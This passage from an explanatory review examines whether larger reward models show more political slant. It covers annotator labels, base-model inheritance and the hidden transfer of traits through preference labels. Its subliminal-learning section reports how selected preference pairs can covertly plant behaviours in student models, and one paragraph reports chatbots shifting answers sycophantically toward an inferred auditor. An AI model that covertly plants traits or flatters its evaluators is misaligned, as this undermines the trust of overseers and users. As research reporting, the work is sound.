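where *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the scores on the two sides. Another is to count the share *q* of pairs in which the left-leaning statement scores higher, often reported as log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is zero when the two sides win equally often. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten changes neither measure. The count ignores how large each gap is, though, so a model that scores every left-leaning statement 0.01 higher looks just as one-sided as a model that scores it 5 higher.

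### Three public reward models

The finding most often cited for a size trend comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements matched by topic, a dataset they call TwinViews-13k. The MIT News article *Study* gives a left-leaning example on health care, "The government should heavily subsidize health care", and a right-leaning one, "Private markets are still the best way to ensure affordable health care".

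The researchers scored the statements with three public reward models: one from the OpenAssistant project with a few hundred million parameters, one from the RAFT project with 3 billion, and UltraRM with 13 billion. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The slant, measured in standard deviations as above, was larger in the larger models.

Three models are too few to establish a trend. If slant had nothing to do with size, it would still rise with size across three models one time in six. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that these three also differ in their base models, training methods and preference data. UltraRM, which has the strongest slant, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled, so part of its slant may come from GPT-4's judgments rather than human annotators'.

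### Reward models trained only on facts

Fulay and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, originally to find out whether training for truthfulness alone would avoid the slant. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and trained them as reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets separately:

- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt language models into giving false answers
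- FEVER, which has claims about people, places and things drawn from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which has science questions
- about 4,000 simple true and false statements that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini

A typical true statement is that the British Museum is in London, and a typical false one is that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The researchers trained each model for one pass and repeated the training on five random splits of each dataset.

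In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward models scored left-leaning TwinViews statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. The gap usually grew with model size. If each combination were an independent coin toss, at least 11 of 12 would favor the left only 0.3% of the time, but the combinations aren't independent. All the models scored the same political statements and were built on Pythia base models, so a lean shared by the Pythia models or a flaw in the statements could affect all 12 results.

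The researchers searched the truth datasets for political content that could explain the slant. They had GPT-4 produce keywords for a standard list of political topics, then read the matching examples. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ, for instance, contained 35 examples about climate change, including a question about the main cause of recent warming. A second check with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little political content. Before training the models, the researchers removed the political examples they had found, but the slant still appeared.

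The researchers also tested whether style could explain the slant. If words like "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to penalize the wording without learning anything about politics. They trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, its slant resembled that of the Pythia models, so wording is a likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its slant showed no clear relationship to the reward models' results. Without the generated facts, at least eight of the nine remaining combinations of dataset and model still slant left. But sequences of three words can't capture tone, hedging or the way an argument is built, so the test doesn't rule out style more broadly.

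The truth datasets contain no preference labels, and an annotator's opinion of rent control or abortion has no bearing on whether the British Museum is in London. **The size trend in models trained on these datasets therefore can't come from annotator ideology.** People did choose which facts and misconceptions to include, and those choices could favor one side a little, but this is different from annotators choosing responses they agree with.

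A larger slant in a larger reward model is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has learned more of its annotators' politics, though annotators' views may well have added to the slant in the three public models.

### How secure is the trend?

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of size. Fulay and colleagues updated every parameter of the 160-million-parameter model but trained the two larger ones with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Any difference between the smallest model and the others could therefore come from the training method rather than size. Comparing the two larger models avoids this problem, but one is only about 2.5 times the size of the other.

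The other weakness is that the researchers compare these models' average raw scores without dividing by the spread. Suppose the smallest model separates true statements from false ones by 1 point and the largest by 3 points. If each also scores left-leaning statements higher by a tenth of that separation, the political gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the larger model's lean is no greater relative to the scale of its scores. Reporting how often the left-leaning statement in a pair scores higher would help to distinguish a stronger lean from a wider spread of scores.

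A reward model has to recognize a political position before it can consistently favor one, so a small model that barely distinguishes the two sides will look neutral. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a 2026 audit of chatbots, found that larger instruction-tuned models mostly leaned left and libertarian, but that a position near the center mainly reflected a lack of consistent political signal. Some of the trend in Pythia could likewise arise because larger models are better at recognizing political positions.

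### Taxation and other exceptions

Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the slant varied by topic. The slant on each topic is the overall effect of a statement's political side plus an adjustment for that topic. The table shows these sums for some of the 15 topics. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only their signs and patterns can be compared.

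| Topic | Public reward models | Truth-trained Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Gun control | −0.72 | −0.05 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Health care | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The public reward models favored the right on only one of the 15 topics, taxation. The adjustment for taxation has a standard error of 0.18, so it is safer to say that their left slant disappears on this topic than that it reverses. The truth-trained models also favored the right on taxation, and favored it more strongly on the death penalty.

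The public models and the truth-trained ones mostly lean furthest on different issues, which is not what one would expect if their slant came from the same source. Across the 15 topics, the correlation between the two sets of adjustments is only about 0.16. Noisy estimates for the public models lower the correlation, but those models also slant very strongly on climate and animal rights, where the truth-trained ones show no comparable slant. Preference data may have added to the slant on those topics, whether through annotators, GPT-4 or the kind of responses available.

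### Explanations that don't involve annotators

Pretraining is probably the leading candidate to explain why reward models score left-leaning statements higher. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 175,000 documents from a version of the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. Language models classified 4.46% of the documents as left-leaning and 1.75% as right-leaning, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. If left-leaning language appears more often near reliable, factual writing, a base model could learn to associate the two. Training it to reward truth would then also raise the scores of left-leaning statements, and a larger base model would have learned the association more thoroughly.

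Ceron and colleagues don't test that chain of events, and their results for Pythia are weak. They compared positions on eight policy issues in the Pile with the answers of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The correlation was 0.66, but the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. They also found that right-leaning documents in the corpora they studied often discuss taxation and markets, which would fit the taxation result. But those documents also often discuss gun laws, and the reward models favored the left on gun control.

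The slant may also arise because some facts line up with party positions. A model that learns to reward mainstream science might reasonably score a statement calling for action on climate change above one that dismisses the problem. That could explain part of the public models' slant. It is a less convincing explanation for the truth-trained models, whose slant on climate was close to their overall average. They leaned furthest left on labor unions, and facts about rivers and museums have very little bearing on that subject.

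The paired political statements may differ in more than ideology. In one TwinViews pair, the left-leaning statement calls for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one calls for restricting marriage to a man and a woman and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The right-leaning statement is harsher and makes a causal claim as well as a demand. A reward model trained to prefer inoffensive or well-supported answers could score it lower without having any general preference for the left, and a larger model might detect the difference more reliably.

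Fulay and colleagues read random samples of the statements and found none that were apolitical or on the wrong side. They also used Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, to classify every statement. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 did much better on a sample of 300 pairs, so the gap may reflect Gemma's limits. Neither check shows that GPT-3.5 wrote equally good arguments for both sides. A better test would use statements that committed liberals and conservatives wrote or approved for their own side.

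### Audits based on opinion surveys

Survey answers avoid some of these problems, since professional pollsters wrote the questions and real people answered them. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced this method for language models that write text. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and compared nine models' answers with those of 60 groups in the US population. For a set of questions *Q*, the alignment between two distributions of answers is

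$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where *N<sub>q</sub>* is the number of possible answers and *W<sub>q</sub>*, the Wasserstein distance, is how far one would have to move people along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Identical distributions give an alignment of 1.

The table compares how closely several OpenAI models align with two groups. OpenAI used human feedback to further train the models whose names begin with "text". Ada has 350 million parameters and davinci has 175 billion.

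| Model | Very conservative people | Very liberal people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.811 | 0.791 | +0.020 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.702 | 0.688 | +0.014 |
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.768 | +0.004 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.708 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.711 | −0.050 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that human-feedback training moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, which made reward models and their annotators obvious possible causes. The shift may also grow with model size. In the table, text-ada-001 is 0.006 more liberal than ada, and text-davinci-001 is 0.015 more liberal than davinci. But davinci was already less conservative than ada before this training, so the training doesn't explain all of the relationship with size. These are tiny differences between a few models, and OpenAI published too little about their training to say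 what else changed.

A high alignment score can also mislead. Suppose a question has four ordered answers and a model spreads its probability evenly over them. Its alignment score is 1, the maximum, with a group that is also evenly split, but 0.70 with a group in which 70% choose the first answer and 10% choose each of the others. The model therefore appears politically closer to the more divided group, even though it has no political preference. This may be why ada, the smallest model, matched every ideological group better than davinci did. Text-davinci-003, by contrast, often put nearly all its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%.

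Elle adapted the method to reward models. A reward model doesn't choose an answer, so Elle had it score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into probabilities:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle applied this to 493 of the Pew questions and to conversations from PRISM, using seven public reward models. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of groups, ranked by how well the model matched them, was much more stable. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party and 0.80 for age, but only 0.42 for education.

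The seven models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly matched people with more extreme political views. This doesn't look much like the left slant in TwinViews, even though UltraRM was in both audits. TwinViews shows which of two firm positions scores higher, while the survey method compares whole distributions of answers and tends to match groups with divided opinions better when a model's scores are close together.

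Converting scores to probabilities also makes the results depend on the scale of the scores again. If two answers differ by 0.5 points, the higher-scoring one gets 62% of the probability. If the same model's scores were ten times as large, it would get 99%. The model's preferences would be identical, but its measured alignment with any group would change. Differences in scale could therefore explain much of the variation in overall alignment between models.

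Two of Elle's reward models came from the same project and the same base family, Pythia, so they can be roughly compared by size. On PRISM, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had an alignment of 0.833 and the 6.9-billion-parameter model had 0.930. But their published names show different training versions, and the smaller model had 2.5 passes over the data while the larger had one. Extra passes can widen score gaps, which would make the smaller model's probabilities more extreme and could lower its alignment. Size also explains little among the other models. Beaver, with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest alignment at 0.732, while a much smaller DeBERTa model reached 0.853.

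Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of the respondent to the prompt, such as their political party, age group or religion. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without the description. One would expect this if the training data never identified who made each choice.

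Models that write text respond much more than reward models to cues about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in all six chatbots it tested, using three different instruments. When the asker was described as a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved the most. The results of a chatbot audit therefore depend partly on the auditor's inferred identity, which is another reason not to treat them as an audit of the reward model used to train the chatbot.

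### Size trends in chatbots

With that caution, audits of policy models provide more comparisons by size. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. They turned each model's agreement with the parties into an imaginary parliament and calculated its average position, from −100% for the party furthest left to 100% for the one furthest right. All the models were left of center, by 9% on average for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% at 32 billion, and 22% for the largest.

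Exler and colleagues tested only a few models and don't know what causes the trend. Newer models also leaned about 3 percentage points further left than older ones of the same size. Their scale follows the seating order in the German parliament and puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as centrist. A model that often answers inconsistently will also tend to land near the center, regardless of its training data.

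*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models appeared to lean further left. It suggests that larger models may "better internalize and reproduce subtle ideological patterns" in their training data. This is close to the hypothesis about reward models, but it is an interpretation of a correlation that the paper didn't test.

Other work finds no consistent relationship between model size and political lean. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarize sets of news articles with equal numbers from the left, center and right. Between 50% and 56% of the Llama 3 models' output leaned right, with little change across sizes. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while the largest moved towards the center-right. Gemma 3 leaned right at both 4 billion parameters (63%) and 27 billion (66%). Summarizing the news is a different task from stating an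 opinion, but if larger models generally leaned left, this would probably show up in both.

### Closer comparisons between reward models

The best recent comparisons by size concern social stereotypes, which overlap with political disagreement but aren't the same as left–right positions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models. In one test, each model scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same sentence. For example, one continuation of a sentence about a Hispanic professor describes him as an illegal immigrant, and the other describes him as a legal citizen.

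Comparing the reward models Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B is close to a controlled test of size. Both started from Llama 3.1 models, and INF-ORM's preference data derive from Skywork's, with an added GPT-4o rating of how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation.

| Stereotype | Skywork-8B | INF-ORM-70B |
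|---|---|---|
| Race (976 pairs) | 57% | 56% |
| Religion (78 pairs) | 60% | 56% |
| Gender (242 pairs) | 36% | 37% |
| Profession (827 pairs) | 42% | 39% |

The larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but almost the same profile. The apparent difference on religion amounts to three pairs. Both models avoid racial stereotypes and prefer gender stereotypes. An overall average would hide this because the two tendencies nearly cancel out.

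InternLM2's reward models also differed little by size. The 7-billion-parameter model made anti-stereotypical choices 67% of the time on both race and religion, and the 20-billion-parameter model did so 69% of the time on race and 70% on religion. The overall share was 59% for both models. On a test of pronouns, the smaller model preferred "she" in 60% of pairs and the larger one in 46%, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that such results can vary a good deal between runs. Changing only the number of inputs a model processed at once altered between 2% and 20% of its pronoun choices.

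Reward models of the same size can differ far more than this. Of two 70-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, one preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation on race in 53% of pairs and "she" in 40%, while the other preferred them in 42% and 77%. The wording of the test can matter as much. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B's overall share of anti-stereotypical choices fell from 59% to 45%.

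Models with better scores on a standard reward-model benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but this relationship disappeared among models from the same base-model family. The family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did, which fits Christian and colleagues' findings on base models.

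## Values that come from the base model instead of the labels

Christian and colleagues detected the base model's influence by having reward models score one-word answers to questions about the best and worst things in the world.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. A researcher can have a reward model score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then sort the tokens by score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search. It is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers, and researchers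 don't have to guess which words to test.

Across ten public reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens. One developer trained two of these models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

The search also found a slant that may come from the labels. Reward models gave low scores to references to some identity groups, including Black people and Jews, and the researchers suspect this is an unintended effect of training for harmlessness. Presumably annotators rejected hateful responses that named these groups, and the models learned to penalize the names.

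For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues added word lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", "friends" and "family", concern relationships. The published dictionary gives some entries as stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion would have counted "winter" and "wing" as forms of "win". They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the ranks of words instead of their raw scores because every reward model has its own scale.

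On the positive questions, the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the ranks reflect approval and not just word familiarity. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would rank higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

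Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The researchers also used a word list more closely tied to politics than agency and communion are. It covers five moral concerns, and psychologists developed it to compare the moral language of liberals and conservatives. In that research, liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity as well. On positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Each family therefore ranked words for one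 typically liberal concern and at least one typically conservative concern higher than the other family did, which doesn't look like a left–right difference. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are also uncertain, because the same family ranked those words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst.

Comparing the ten models also can't separate the effect of family from the effect of size, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. To show that the base model is responsible, the researchers had to examine the base models themselves and then train their own reward models.

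### The reward implied by two language models

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token rather than giving a reward score. Christian and colleagues compared these probabilities in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative questions. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before either company trained its model on human feedback.

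They then turned the comparison into a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty changes a starting model π<sub>1</sub> into a new model π<sub>2</sub> by raising the probability of high-reward responses:

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

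$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) is the same for every response to a prompt and so doesn't affect their order. (The DPO score used in Ali and colleagues' experiments has the same form.) Nothing in the second formula requires that anyone actually trained one model from the other. One can take Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, and work out which reward *would* have turned Gemma into Llama.

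The plain log-ratio has a practical flaw. Most of the vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities produce huge ratios. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_1+\pi_2\big)\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

The table works through three answers with invented probabilities.

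| Answer | First model | Second model | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 40% | +2.08 | +0.47 |
| "Love" | 60% | 10% | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| A stray code fragment | one in a trillion | one in a billion | +6.91 | almost 0 |

The code fragment would be the second model's most distinctive value by the plain log-ratio. The weighting removes it and leaves "Freedom" at one end and "Love" at the other.

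To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. The weighted score ranked all ten words at the top. When they compared the real Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest of all 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. They hadn't set up the method to look for agency or communion, so this is good evidence that the difference is among the largest between the two models, at least on this one question.

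### Same labels, different base models

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the same two instruction-tuned models, Llama at 3 billion parameters and Gemma at 2 billion, using identical data and settings for both. They trained on either Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, or samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on it.

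When the two reward models were trained on the Skywork data, the gap between them was widest at the start. The labels narrowed it over the first four checkpoints, but it stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

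The source of the labels made little difference to the final gap, but the number of labels mattered. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, far more than the 7,000 in HelpSteer2. This fits the theoretical expectation that inherited values show most when labels are few.

Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't a safe threshold. The researchers also trained reward models on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. With the Skywork data, its gap didn't narrow and may have widened, and with the largest dataset, Qwen still differed from both of the others. The second exception is a pair of public reward models, built on Gemma and Llama by other developers, that still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method includes a regularizer that preserves the base model's ability to write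 text and may also preserve its values.

The in-house reward models may also have kept more of their base models' values than usual because the researchers trained them with LoRA, which tends to make a model forget less of what it knew. Updating every parameter might remove an inherited value with fewer labels, but the study didn't test this.

### Larger base models differ more

The part of the study most relevant to size compares language models, not reward models. Christian and colleagues calculated the implicit reward between each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and each of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model for every Llama model, and it also grew with the size of the Llama model, with one exception. The table gives the scores for different sizes of Gemma, with Llama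 fixed at 3 billion parameters.

| Gemma 2 parameters | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion | +0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion | +1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The pattern is regular, but it comes from only one question, one pair of words, and ten language models that each appear in several comparisons. The models are instruction-tuned versions that Google and Meta had already trained on their own feedback, so some of the growth could come from those companies' annotators. The researchers traced the difference to the purely pretrained versions only at the smallest sizes.

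The gap may grow simply because larger models are more confident, even if values don't diverge. In the invented example, a larger version of the first model might give "Love" 90% instead of 60% and "Freedom" 1% instead of 5%. It would rank the two words the same way, but the gap would rise from 1.09 to 1.85. In the real figures, nearly all of the growth between 9 and 27 billion parameters comes from "Freedom", to which the larger Gemma gave even less probability.

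Some independent evidence suggests that confidence rises with size. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models choose between 500 possible states of the world, and larger models chose more decisively and contradicted themselves less. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 models and disputes the general claim. On one of its measures of consistency, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. It also notes that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes any effect of size hard to isolate.

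It is unknown whether reward models inherit the growing gap. Christian and colleagues trained reward models only at 2 and 3 billion parameters, and they left scaling laws for model size and data quantity to future work.

### Why this confounds the question

Developers nearly always build a larger reward model from a larger base model, so capacity and inherited values change together. Suppose a small reward model has a left slant of 0.15, with 0.10 from the labels and 0.05 from the base model, and a larger one has a slant of 0.37, with 0.12 from the labels and 0.25 from the base model. The base model accounts for 0.20 of the 0.22 increase, but someone who measures only the total slant may conclude that the larger model picked up subtler annotator ideology. The slant of the truth-trained Pythia models also usually grew with size, even though none of it came from annotators.

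The confound can also hide what a reward model learned from the labels. If the larger base model leaned right while the annotators leaned left, the larger reward model could look neutral even though it had learned the annotators' views more accurately than the smaller one.

More labels should reduce the problem, but it isn't clear how many a large model needs. It may need more because its inherited values are stronger, or fewer because it learns more from each label. The figure of 100,000 pairs comes from small models, so it can't be used to decide between these possibilities.

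### Separating the labels from the base model

Training twin reward models on opposite labels, as in the missing experiment described earlier, isolates the effect of the labels at each size. To isolate the effect of the base model, researchers can hold the labels fixed and change the base model. A full design does both by training every base model on every set of labels.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, compared policy models trained with each of the eight combinations of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two training methods. In their test, the language model chooses what to tell someone whose cake deserves, for example, one star out of five. A statistical model of polite speech then estimates how much weight the language model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing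 to be both. The largest shifts in these weights came in the first quarter of training, much as in the reward models, and the base model seemed to have a more lasting influence than the feedback data or the training method. All the models were of similar size.

The closest equivalent for reward models is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which trained 120 of them from several base models, using two main preference datasets. Each had a slight tendency to rank text written by its own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. This remained true among reward models trained on the same data. The labels also had an effect. Reward models trained on data that included responses from a model called Tulu favored Tulu's writing more.

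Base models differ in many ways at once, including their pretraining text, design and developers. *Helping or Herding?* describes a cleaner comparison, using models that differed only in random seed. The researchers pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when one was used to choose the best of several responses, other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen response higher than those from different runs did, and the gap remained at the largest size.

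In an extreme case from an artificial setting, Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities, using only examples in which all four cities came from the same region. When they tested the models across regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had done almost equally well in pretraining. Accuracy within a region was a poor guide to accuracy across regions. If preference training works similarly, we can't tell from held-out accuracy how a reward model will score political statements unlike its training pairs.

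A researcher can also measure the base model's lean from its log-probabilities before any preference training. Reward scores aren't available at that stage because the new output layer is still untrained. If the lean in the log-probabilities predicts the reward model's later lean across several model sizes, the base model is a likely source.

Researchers could also vary capacity while keeping pretraining fixed, by taking a single large base model and changing only how many parameters the preference labels can adjust. One way is to change the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many independent directions each update can use. If a stronger slant appeared only with more adjustable parameters, neither a different pretraining corpus nor a better-informed base model could explain it. This wouldn't reproduce every effect of making a model larger, but it would test the part of the hypothesis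 about capacity to fit labels.

### Traits that pass through an AI's labels

The base model also matters when a language model supplies the preference labels, because those labels may pass on traits that no reader would find in the responses. The idea comes from subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before.

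Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. When they do, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, even when those outputs are only numbers, also tends to move the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. The student then becomes more like the teacher in other respects.

Later work confirms that a shared base model makes a large difference, though it isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many teacher-student pairs of small models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the target animal than any control, and the median rise among those was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in initial parameters and the order of pretraining data, 19% of students did,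 and the median rise was 0.8 points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student that shared its teacher's base model improved from about 27% to 60% at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from a different family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

A preference label contains much less information than a sequence of numbers, but it can still pass a judge's preference on to a student model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number sequences per prompt. A judge built on the same model, but instructed to love a certain animal, picked the best and worst sequences. The researchers used DPO to train one copy of the student on these labels and another on the reversed labels. The first copy gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did on 82%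 of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas.

This setup strongly favored the trait. The labels recorded only how much more likely each sequence became when the judge had the animal instruction, which subtracts everything else that affects its judgment. When the judge instead compared two sequences and named its choice, as AI labelers normally do, the instruction alone no longer produced the expected effect.

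Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the subtraction and used the judge's whole score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They detected transfer in 18 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by several percent, and they rarely altered the student's actual answers. In two combinations, transfer still occurred when they replaced the scores with rankings, so the order of the responses can be enough to transmit a trait. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model with 8 billion parameters, even one from the student's family. Those judges still scored text differently depending on their animal, but they gave high scores to different strings than the ones that would have shifted the student.

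Another method, logit-linear selection, does work across model families. It filters an existing preference dataset, keeping the pairs whose preferred response becomes relatively more likely when a model is given a particular instruction. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet training on them produces the behavior it describes, even in different student models. A consistent tilt across thousands of ordinary pairs can therefore teach a model a behavior that is hard to see in any single pair. Here the tilt comes from deliberate selection, so the result doesn't show how often human annotators produce one.

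These effects don't seem to require a large capacity to fit the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Nief and colleagues had found that transfer peaked at a medium adapter size and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues attribute that peak to learning rates that didn't suit every adapter size, and they got similar increases in transfer from other methods that restrict how far a model can move. Small adapters also picked up the hidden trait from selected preference pairs more strongly than full fine-tuning did, wherever the trait transferred. More distinct examples also strengthened transfer.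 Adapter size isn't the same as model size, but the result counts against the assumption that more capacity to fit the labels always means picking up subtler traits.

None of these experiments trained a separate reward model, so the risk to reward models is an inference. That risk should be greatest when a developer uses the same base model to judge responses and to initialize the reward model. It should be much smaller for an open reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, because the two have different base models. Human annotators share no parameters with a reward model, so it can learn their politics only from features of the responses they choose.

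## What probes find inside reward models

A reward model computes a score from its internal activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes a text. Audits and exhaustive token search examine only the final scores. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to test what information the model has available when it computes a score.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes left-leaning answers from right-leaning ones. The first step is to collect several hundred answers of known political lean, run each through the model, and save the activations at one chosen point, such as the final layer at the last word. Each answer is now a list of numbers, *x*. The second step is to find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the lean, *y*. A common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights θ that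 minimize

$$\sum_i\big(y_i-\theta^{\top}x_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

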